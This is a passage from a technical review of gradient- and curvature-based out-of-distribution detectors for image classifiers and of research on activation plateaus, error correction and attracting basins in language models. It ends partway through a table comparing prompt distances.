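The slope of the probability is 210 times as large for the unfamiliar input, while the slope of the average log-probability is 2.5 times as large for the familiar one. GradNorm uses the average log-probability, because the divergence from a uniform target is minus that average plus a constant. Every slope in the last four rows is a function of p alone, so which input has the larger slope depends on the quantity being differentiated, even though the logits respond identically to both inputs.

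The claim that "gradients are larger for unfamiliar inputs" means little without specifying which function is differentiated and with respect to which variable. Before GradNorm, Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar inputs to produce larger weight gradients, because the network would have to change more to learn them. Huang and colleagues expected the opposite, even though both groups used a uniform target.

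### Do the gradients add anything?

GradNorm's two factors are available once the network has classified the image, so computing the score requires no differentiation. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that much of the signal in gradient-based detectors can also be obtained without differentiation.

They compared gradient scores on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, using the other two datasets as unfamiliar inputs each time. One was a score of their own, ExGrad, which averages the size of the log-probability gradient over labels drawn from the network's prediction. For the final layer it equals

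2‖h‖₁ × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

They then dropped the feature size from GradNorm and ExGrad and kept only the factor that depends on the probabilities.

| Score | With gradients | Output factor only |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| ExGrad | 92.6% | 93.3% |

The two output factors had the highest average AUROCs of all the scores tested. The differences among the best scores are small compared with the variation between pairs of datasets, so their ranking is uncertain. Still, removing the gradients did not clearly lower the AUROC, which suggests that they are not essential.

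Including gradients from every layer didn't help much either. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, ExGrad gained 0.1 points and GradNorm lost 1.4. Huang and colleagues had found a larger loss on ImageNet, where including every layer raised GradNorm's FPR95 from 54.7% to 69.4%. These results count somewhat against the idea that unfamiliar inputs require large changes throughout the network.

The feature size may matter more with many classes, because the output factor then barely changes even when the network becomes much less confident. If a network divides its probability equally among n of C classes, GradNorm's output factor is 2(1 − n/C). With 1,000 classes, this is 1.998 when all the probability is on one class and 1.98 when it is split between ten. Huang and colleagues found that the product of the two factors worked better than either alone. The feature size therefore helps GradNorm work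 as a score, but it isn't a gradient either.

The critique applies less directly to ODIN and PRO. Both nudge an image using the slopes of the whole network with respect to the pixels, which the image's features and probabilities don't determine. PRO's improvement over GEN on the robust CIFAR-10 network is therefore better evidence than any GradNorm result that sensitivity adds information.

### Curvature with respect to the weights

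Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a second-order sensitivity, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for the average loss over each dataset. This eigenvalue is the sharpest curvature in any direction of weight change.

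| Network trained on | Familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The order is the same on all four datasets, although the gap between familiar and far-OOD images shrinks from a factor of 17 on CIFAR-10 to a factor of 3 on ImageNet. None of these figures measures how the output responds to a change in the image.

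Computing this Hessian for every incoming image would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses a cheaper substitute. It takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits and finds its curvature with respect to the final-layer features. Since the final layer is linear, the total curvature (the trace of the Hessian) is

Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²,

where wₖ holds the final-layer weights for class k. A larger value marks an unfamiliar input.

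The objection that Igoe and colleagues raised applies here too. The weights wₖ are the same for every image, so the score varies only with the probabilities. If all the wₖ have length a and are perpendicular to one another, the score equals a²Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), a constant times the output factor of ExGrad, so the curvature detector is then a measure of confidence.

FOLD also rescales the features before computing the probabilities, dividing them by their length raised to the power α. Much of its advantage comes from this step. On CIFAR-10, rescaling raised FOLD's AUROC from 89.7% to 92.5%, but it also raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 89.8% to 92.0%. The best α was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. A bad choice can greatly reduce the detector's accuracy, and on ImageNet-200, setting α to 1 cut FOLD's AUROC to 62.2%.

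FOLD averaged 87.2% over the four datasets, compared with 86.2% for KNN and 86.3% for ReAct, which clips unusually large activations. FOLD and ReAct combined reached 87.9%, which is the source of the reported 1.63-point gain. When an automatic procedure chose α using only familiar images, FOLD averaged 86.24%, practically the same as KNN's 86.23%. The curvature findings are consistent, but they have so far improved detection only slightly.

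### The direction of a gradient

A gradient's direction may be more informative than its size. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) differentiates a single number computed from the logits, such as the largest logit, with respect to the weights of one layer. In a well-trained classifier, images of the same class produce similar gradients, so the training gradients lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. GradPCA estimates this subspace by averaging the gradients within each class and finding the principal components of the averages.

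For a new image, GradPCA subtracts the overall mean from the gradient, projects this centered gradient onto the subspace, and divides the projection's length by the centered gradient's length. If the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, a centered gradient of (3, 0, 4) has length 5 and its projection has length 3, so the score is 0.6. A low score marks an unfamiliar input. Multiplying the centered gradient by 100 would not change the score, so GradPCA can be used without settling the dispute over whether familiar inputs have larger or smaller gradients.

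Seleznova and colleagues also prove a one-sided guarantee. If the gradients of familiar inputs lie exactly in a subspace, any input whose gradient lies outside it must come from outside the training distribution, provided the gradient varies continuously near that input. An unfamiliar input can still have a gradient inside the subspace. Real gradients lie only approximately in the subspace, so a second version of the theorem requires the score to fall below a margin that depends on the approximation error.

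Of the methods compared, GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across six image classifiers. On a CIFAR-100 network pretrained on a larger dataset, it reached 94.0%, ahead of KNN at 92.2%. But kernel PCA, which looks for a similar low-dimensional structure in the network's activations without using gradients, reached 95.4%. The structure was useful on this network, but looking for it in the activations worked better than looking for it in the gradients.

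In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) use gradients to decide which features to remove. They differentiate the predicted class's logit with respect to the network's late features, zero the 5% of features with the largest derivatives, and estimate the new logits from the gradients already computed. The network's confidence should drop more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, because the high logits of unfamiliar inputs often depend on a few features.

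Suppose 100 features contribute to a logit of 10. If each contributes 0.1, removing five lowers the logit to 9.5. If the five most sensitive features contribute 1.6 each, removing them lowers it to 2. The method therefore tests how concentrated the evidence for a class is. If only a linear layer follows the features, the derivatives are that layer's weights and are the same for every image with the same predicted class, so the information about an individual image comes from its features.

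With DenseNet, a 101-layer network, the method's AUROC was 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.6% on CIFAR-100. The best competing method, which estimates the density of the training features, reached 97.2% and 92.5%. The difference in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was larger, at 7.9% against 13.9%. These figures are averages over six test sets, which include textures, scenes and house numbers, so they are weak evidence of how well the method detects near-OOD photographs.

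### Rankings that change with the training recipe

A detector that performs best on one network may do badly on another with the same architecture. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes, such as adversarial training, stronger data augmentation and longer schedules. They divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes.

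The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained 21%, far more than either did alone. Excluding near-OOD images, which are difficult for every detector, raised the pairing's share to 33%.

GradNorm was among the weaker detectors overall but had its best or nearly best result on the original ResNet-50 recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have unintentionally tuned many detectors to this recipe. In ImageNet tests by Chen and colleagues, GradNorm's AUROC on far-OOD images was 90.3% for the standard network, the highest in that comparison. It fell to 72.3% for a network trained with PixMix, which mixes photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures. The AUROC of plain confidence hardly changed, from 85.2% to 85.6%.

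Higher accuracy on familiar images doesn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar ones. The average AUROC across detectors rose with accuracy up to the level of the original training recipe, then fell slightly. Training recipes such as mixup make the features more compact and narrow the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Detectors that depend on confidence also tend to reject familiar images that the network misclassifies. Confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. For KNN, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. Gradient scores that depend mostly on confidence probably share this weakness.

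In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They relate the rankings to neural collapse, the tendency of training to pull the final features of each class toward one point and to align the final-layer weights with those points.

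On the convolutional networks, whose features had strongly collapsed, scores based on the logits did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on distances to class centres or decision boundaries did better as the images became less familiar. The transformers' features had collapsed much less, which favoured gradient scores and scores that measure how well a low-dimensional subspace reconstructs the features. Gradient scores had only a modest advantage, however. On the transformers, GradNorm was statistically tied for best in only one setting. First projecting the features onto the main directions of variation within the predicted class raised that to four settings.

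They also trained a simple model to recommend detectors using only measurements of neural collapse and no unfamiliar images. Its recommendations carried over well from one small convolutional architecture to another, but on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers they did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. Nobody can yet tell from a network's features which detector will suit it.

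### When sensitivity is a usable flag

The table compares the AUROC of gradient-based detectors with that of strong detectors that don't use gradients. The test images differ between some rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Network | Uses gradients | Uses no gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | PRO with GEN: 91.8% | KNN: 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, robust to corruptions | PRO with GEN: 95.0% | KNN: 93.3% |
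| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Gradient Short-Circuit: 98.0% | Feature density: 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained on a larger dataset | GradPCA: 94.0% | Kernel PCA: 95.4% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | PRO with temperature scaling: 84.4% | ASH: 88.7% |

Sensitivity is competitive on small datasets, and its strongest results come from a network trained to be steady around familiar images. On ImageNet it is well behind the best methods. ASH, which removes weak activations and rescales the rest, beats the best version of PRO by more than four points, and GradNorm reaches only 83.3% on the same five test sets. But on the standard CIFAR-10 network, ASH has an AUROC of 77.4%, below that of plain confidence.

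Even where sensitivity works, the user has to choose the sign and size of the nudge. OpenOOD tunes such settings on held-out images that include unfamiliar ones, which helps only if later unfamiliar inputs resemble them. In the CIFAR-10 results, for example, lowering the confidence of every image made unfamiliar photographs easier to detect but MNIST digits harder. A detector based on distances between features, such as KNN, is therefore safer when the user cannot predict what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. The user can add a sensitivity score if it improves results on a varied set of test images.

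## Are language models flat around the activations that real text produces?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so slopes with respect to the input, which can be measured for an image because its pixels can become slightly brighter, have no direct equivalent for text. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a vector, which can change by any amount, so researchers measure sensitivity there.

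### The residual stream and activation patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with one vector x per token, and each layer adds to it twice:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small fully connected network that processes each token's vector separately. The outputs of both steps are added to a running total called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and token is an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, each activation has 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

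Activation patching replaces one activation with another vector and then runs the remaining layers as usual. Those layers form a function with a continuous input, so we can ask whether it is flat near the data. Here the data are natural activations, the vectors that the model produces when it processes real text, instead of real images. If natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, a random change to one is mostly perpendicular to that surface, and a blend of two is an intermediate point.

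### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text and took the last token's activation from near the start of the model. They rotated this activation in random directions without changing its length, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. For comparison, they repeated this with synthetic activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

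Rotating a natural activation barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68% of its own length. The output started to change immediately when the rotation began from a synthetic activation. The flat region around a natural activation is called an activation plateau.

The divergence exaggerates how flat a plateau is. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and can never be negative, so for any smooth network it starts with a slope of zero. Halving a small change in the logits cuts the divergence to a quarter. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a step-shaped curve even when they perturbed the activation after the last layer, where no later layer could correct the change. When they instead measured the distance between the original and perturbed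 activations at the last layer, it rose steadily from the start and then more steeply, so a plateau has a gentle slope rather than a slope of zero.

The same measure applies to both natural and synthetic activations, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why they differ. The difference also appears when the output is measured by distance at the last layer, which softmax saturation cannot affect.

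### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a prediction about superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then overlap, so each active feature also produces a faint signal along many others. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, this interference would build up from layer to layer unless something suppressed it. The error-correction hypothesis is that language models suppress it by damping small amounts of many features while passing on large amounts of a few.

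Suppose an activation contains about 100 active features out of 20,000. A random perturbation changes thousands of features by tiny amounts, which the model can suppress, so the output stays nearly the same. A perturbation of the same length concentrated on a few features changes each one more, so it should exceed the threshold for suppression sooner.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested this second prediction by perturbing natural activations towards other natural ones, which should differ from the originals in a few hundred features. These perturbations changed the output at smaller sizes than perturbations towards synthetic activations did. Heimersheim and Mendel called the more effective directions "sensitive directions".

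### A flaw in the comparison

Heimersheim later lost confidence in the sensitive-directions result because of a follow-up study. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out that the direction from a base activation x to a target t is t − x, so moving along it removes the original features as well as adding new ones. If x and t have equal length and are perpendicular, a step as long as x removes 71% of x.

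They compared these directions, which subtract the original activation x, with differences between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, on about two million tokens in the middle of GPT-2 small. The directions that subtract x changed the output more. When they used t₁ − t₂ instead, differences between natural activations had almost the same effect as differences between synthetic ones.

Directions drawn evenly from the whole space had much less effect than either, because natural activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A fair random baseline therefore has to match their covariance. Using such baselines also resolved most of an earlier puzzle about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Replacing an activation with its SAE approximation had seemed to damage the output far more than random noise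 of the same length. The damage was roughly the same as that from the new baselines, although this varied between layers.

The criticism applies less to rotations, because a rotation by a given angle removes the same amount of x whatever the target is. The subtraction therefore can't favour one target over another. Heimersheim and Mendel found that natural targets changed the output earlier with rotations too, but only in a preliminary test. The criticism also applies less to the plateau result, which compares different starting points perturbed in the same way.

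### Stable regions between prompts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and interpolated linearly between them. They then measured how far the final activation moved from its value for the first prompt.

Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the final activation hardly changed at first, changed sharply near the middle, and then hardly changed again. Between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text ending in "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions and that similar prompts often share one. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger models, possibly because these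 models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

The output has to change somewhere between two prompts with different continuations, so the change is informative only if it is concentrated in a short stretch. Janiak and colleagues show that training concentrates it. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the curves of output change were close to straight in untrained models and became steeper in the middle as training progressed. Among models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had steeper curves. Image classifiers similarly learn to magnify the input space near decision boundaries.

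Stable regions are much larger than linear regions. A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed only one stable-region boundary, but hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone switched sign along it. Most of those switches evidently had little effect on the output, as Gamba and colleagues found for image classifiers.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. A later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the result may depend on the model version or the type of perturbation.

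### Synthetic activations built from features

If a natural activation is just a sum of features, an artificial sum of features should also have a plateau around it. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with two kinds of artificial activation. They made the simpler kind by replacing each active SAE feature in a natural activation with another that is active about equally often. For the more structured kind, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

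They first used the artificial activations as targets, moving natural activations towards them in steps of 0.5. The output changed fastest after an average of 41 steps when the target was another natural activation, 43 when it was structured, 50 when it was the simpler kind, and 52 when it was Gaussian. The structured activations therefore made realistic targets. However, this test subtracts the original activation, so it has the flaw Lee and Heimersheim identified.

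They then used the artificial activations as starting points. The structured activations had plateaus no larger than those of Gaussian activations, and the simpler activations had even smaller plateaus. Natural activations had clearly larger plateaus, and the SAE's approximation error explained little of the difference.

This is evidence against a simple version of the error-correction hypothesis, in which any sparse combination of features would have a plateau around it. Natural activations must have further structure that matters, such as which features tend to occur together. Plateaus around the manifold of natural activations would explain the result, because most arbitrary combinations of features would lie off that manifold.

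### Where plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLPs. They blended the early activations of two prompts that differed only in the last token, then recorded the resulting activations at every later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper as the blend passed through more layers.

Weak effects in many layers can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose a blend is a fraction t of the way from one activation to the other, and each layer changes t to 3t² − 2t³. This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and has a slope of only 1.5 at the midpoint. A blend that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005 over four layers, so it ends almost exactly at the first activation. The slope at the midpoint across all four layers is 1.5⁴, or about 5.

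To find which part of the layers caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the output of either the attention steps or the MLPs at its average over the whole path. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference. The Jacobian norm of the MLPs also spiked at the boundary, where more of their units switched sign. Novak and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers.

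*In search of natural features* finds a related effect in the MLPs of a GPT-2 small model without normalization layers. It measures how much more strongly an MLP amplifies a direction when the activation has a large component along it than when the component is small. A large difference means the MLP works like a noise gate, passing strong signals and suppressing weak ones. Natural activations scored higher than random directions, and SAE features scored higher still, but the highest-scoring directions were not SAE features. In one layer, a search from over 100,000 starting points always ended at one of four directions, which were associated with the word "the", spaces, the middles of words, and abstract nouns. These results are preliminary, but they suggest the MLPs do more than protect the features that SAEs find.

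### Are features more sensitive than their mixtures?

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the hypothesis more directly. If a model suppresses small amounts of each feature separately, a perturbation split between two features should need to be larger to affect the output than one concentrated on either feature.

They rotated activations near the start of Gemma-2-9B and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model exceeded a threshold. Let α₁ and α₂ be this angle for two perpendicular directions, and let α be the angle for a mixture of cos φ parts of the first and sin φ parts of the second. They fitted the exponent p in

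(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Suppose both directions leave the plateau at the same angle. For an equal mixture, the equation gives

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁.

The mixture leaves the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions if p is 2, and at a larger angle if p is above 2. As p tends to infinity, the required sin α approaches 1.41 times that of a pure direction, because the output then responds only when one of the two components reaches its own threshold.

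The table gives the average p for six kinds of direction.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average difference between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal component of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between the activations of paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers. The last three rows are controls. Averages of random differences are the strictest control because, like contrastive directions, they are computed from real activations, but they do not isolate a concept.

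Contrastive directions also had average exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the model, the layers, the threshold or the measure of output change. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2. MELBO provides the weakest evidence because its interval almost reaches 2 and its search for the most sensitive directions may favour those whose mixtures are less sensitive.

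With p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two features requires a value of sin α only 6% larger than a single feature does. But interference spreads over many features. Under the same model of the response, a mixture of n equally sensitive perpendicular directions requires a value n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which is 49% larger for 100 features. The true effect may be larger still, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

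An exponent p of 2 would not be enough for error correction in superposition. If the later layers were linear for perturbations as large as v, the squared change in their output would be vᵀJᵀJv, where J is their Jacobian, and p would be 2. The matrix JᵀJ has only as many eigenvalues as the activation has dimensions, so when there are more features than dimensions, the output can't be more sensitive to every feature direction than to mixtures of them. This limit doesn't apply when p is above 2.

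An exponent above 2 shows that the later layers respond nonlinearly, in a way that favours some meaningful directions over their mixtures, but it does not prove that the model corrects errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that directions chosen to maximise the exponent p do not generally behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

### Attracting basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied three newer models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They moved an activation x around a circle centred on the origin,

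γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1 and u is a perpendicular direction of length 1. They then sent every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured the speed of the output as θ changed. This is the directional slope along the circle. A low speed means that the layers push nearby points together, relative to other parts of the circle.

The speed was low around natural activations and peaked roughly 90 degrees away on either side, but low speed didn't distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones. The clearest difference appeared after several layers, on circles through two activations. Two natural activations had separate low-speed basins with a barrier of higher speed between them, while two synthetic activations usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938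 and 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation.

Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins, and argue that successive layers pull unusual activations back towards natural ones. Part of their evidence is how the length of activations changes across layers. Natural activations generally get longer. Synthetic activations often got shorter at first, which requires a layer to add a vector that partly cancels its input, and then began to grow at a more natural rate. This fits a gradual correction, but every layer also adds its own output, which could make an unusual vector look more typical by diluting it.

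Basins also help predict the effect of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, using the difference between its average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia as the vector. A fixed amount of steering can fall short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it. Their adaptive method moved each activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table shows the share of 10,000 tokens for which the model's most probable next token was Chinese after steering.

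| Steering strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The adaptive method gained only 1.0 point over tuned steering on Wikipedia and 3.1 points on other web text, but it chose the steering strength without seeing which tokens the model would produce. The basins therefore contain some information about where the model's behaviour changes. The reported 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens is relative, from 8.2% to 6.6% of tokens on the other web text.

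In a separate demonstration, moving a single activation into a basin associated with refusal made an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

### Simpler explanations

In the comments on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader called Lawrence argued that neither of its findings requires superposition. A model that predicts text well must give similar outputs for slightly different inputs, so its output should be stable around natural activations, but training does not require the same stability around synthetic ones. Random directions should also have little effect, because they are nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses.

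Near-perpendicularity may explain much of the difference between random and meaningful directions. It does not explain why the same random step has less effect when it starts from a natural activation than from a synthetic one, or why p is above 2. The argument from good predictions explains why stability would be useful, but not how the layers achieve it. Heimersheim accepted that the results do not distinguish models with superposition from models without it, but argued that some form of error correction was still necessary.

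Normalization is another possible explanation for flatness, because it can offset part of a perturbation's effect. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each attention step and MLP, so a change in length alone has little effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. On the tokens where a head mattered most, the change in rescaling alone made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect on the output.

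Normalization is a poor explanation for plateaus, however, because they also appear in experiments that rotate activations without changing their length, and rescaling does not undo a rotation. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) finds that changes in direction can harm next-token prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changes in length in Pythia models. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found almost identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without normalization. A model can evidently have plateaus without normalization, though this one started as an ordinary GPT-2 and lost its normalization through further training, so it may have kept plateaus that normalization helped to create.

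In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. But this happens on ordinary text, so it does not show that the layers remove unusual perturbations.

The remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. MLPs could suppress small amounts of individual features, or move any activation near the manifold back towards it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the second account is broadly consistent with their results. It also fits the absence of plateaus around artificial combinations of features. The exponent is better evidence for the first account, because it depends on which directions count as features.

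Whatever the mechanism is, it doesn't erase perturbations completely. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gave models two copies of a sentence and perturbed the activations of only one. The models could identify the perturbed copy, so some trace of the perturbation must have reached their output.

### How this differs from image classifiers

Adversarial examples show that tiny changes that move an image off the data manifold can flip a classifier's prediction. In language models, random changes to an activation probably also move it off the manifold of activations that real text produces, yet they have unusually little effect. Changes along directions that correspond to a concept have more effect.

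Part of this contrast comes from the choice of perturbation. Random noise has little effect on image classifiers too, and the digit classifier that Bordt and colleagues measured was also less sensitive to the average normal direction than to the average tangent one. Adversarial attacks search for the most sensitive direction. MELBO runs a similar search in language models, and the directions it finds can steer the text in interpretable ways. Interpretable output doesn't show that a direction stays on the manifold, because an adversarial perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole also has an interpretable output. With images, people can see that the perturbation itself looks like noise, but they can't judge an activation by eye. Low sensitivity to random directions therefore doesn't show that language models lack sensitive directions that leave the manifold.

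The results are also compatible with those of Mackey and colleagues, who found that the Jacobian at individual activations of a language model divides between tangent and normal directions roughly as expected by chance. A Jacobian describes the response to extremely small changes, while a plateau is defined by how far an activation can move before the output changes sharply. Two directions can have the same slope at the activation even if moving along one leaves the plateau at 20 degrees and moving along the other leaves it at 60.

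## What happens when a language model receives embeddings or activations that no text produces?

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it before the first layer. Text can supply only one embedding for each token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-2 small means 50,257 vectors in a space of 768 dimensions. No text produces the other vectors in that space, but the model still computes an output when given one. Researchers create such inputs by blending the embeddings of two tokens or by optimizing a vector with gradient descent. They also overwrite activations in later layers, which can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

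### The shape of the token embeddings

Token embeddings could look like a sample from a smooth surface, although a finite set of points can't strictly be one. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested for this resemblance by counting how many other embeddings lie within a distance r of each token's embedding. On a smooth surface, as in the nearest-neighbour estimates for images, the logarithm of the count rises linearly with the logarithm of r, with a slope equal to the surface's dimension. A sudden change of slope at short distances is evidence against a smooth, gently curved surface.

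The test detected significant changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma 7B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 54 in Pythia 6.9B, or about one token in a thousand. A single irregular point rules out a manifold, but the test was inconclusive for most of the vocabulary. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so the more striking result is that the short-distance estimates of dimension for the middle half of GPT-2's tokens ranged from 20 to 531. Some of that spread is probably estimation error.

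A strongly curved manifold could produce the same changes of slope. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens get less stable responses, but they support this with a theorem and did not measure responses. An earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), describes the embeddings as a stratified manifold, which joins pieces of different dimension, like a sheet with a thread attached.

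### Blended tokens

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" that matched no known token. As the share of bananas grew, Llama 3's answer to whether the blend was red shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". Llama 3 treated every blend as a fruit. When asked for the most common colour, it answered green for intermediate blends, as did some of the other models tested.

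They conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. Averaging a model's outputs for the two fruits could produce the same answer. For example, a model might give red, green and yellow probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for apples, and 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60 for bananas. Averaging the two sets of logits would give green a probability of 0.72, although it was not the most likely color for either fruit.

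Marro and colleagues also gave models fractions of a token. The attention step takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, so multiplying a token's weight by one half makes it count as half a token. They gave Llama 3 a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. As they reduced the weight of those four words, the model's answers included 4, 3, 2 and 1. Across 200 similar tasks, models gave nearly three times as many distinct answers as they would if they treated tokens as indivisible.

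*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) predicted that the space between token embeddings would be "highly jagged and unruly" because models never see it in training. Blends of token embeddings suggest that it is more orderly, at least between related words, although the model's output can still change quickly there.

### Sensitivity between two prompts

Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, measured how quickly the next-token probabilities change with the embeddings. They used the pullback Fisher metric, which applies the matrix that Grementieri and Fioresi used for images to a whole prompt. For a small change δ in the embeddings, let c = Jδ be the resulting change in the logits, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. The squared size of δ is then

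‖δ‖² = Σᵥ pᵥ(cᵥ − c̄)²,

where pᵥ is the probability of token v and c̄ is the average of the cᵥ, weighted by those probabilities. Half of this is approximately the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. As in the image version, saturation shrinks this size when the model is confident.

Most directions have no effect on the next-token probabilities to first order. A prompt of n tokens with embeddings of width d has nd input numbers. In both models that Cavanagh and colleagues studied, the logits depend on those inputs only through a final activation of d numbers. At most d independent directions can therefore matter, which leaves at least

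nd − d = (n − 1)d

insensitive ones. For a nine-token prompt in GPT-2 small, that is at least 6,144 of 6,912 directions.

This count follows from the architecture, so it applies to real prompts, blends and untrained models. The insensitive directions need not be normal to any data manifold. A finite step along them can still change the output, and a change that does not affect the next token could still affect later ones.

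To test the metric, they took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. They then ranked pairs of versions by each of several distances and compared these rankings with the ranking by actual change in the next-token probabilities. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Distance between prompts | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
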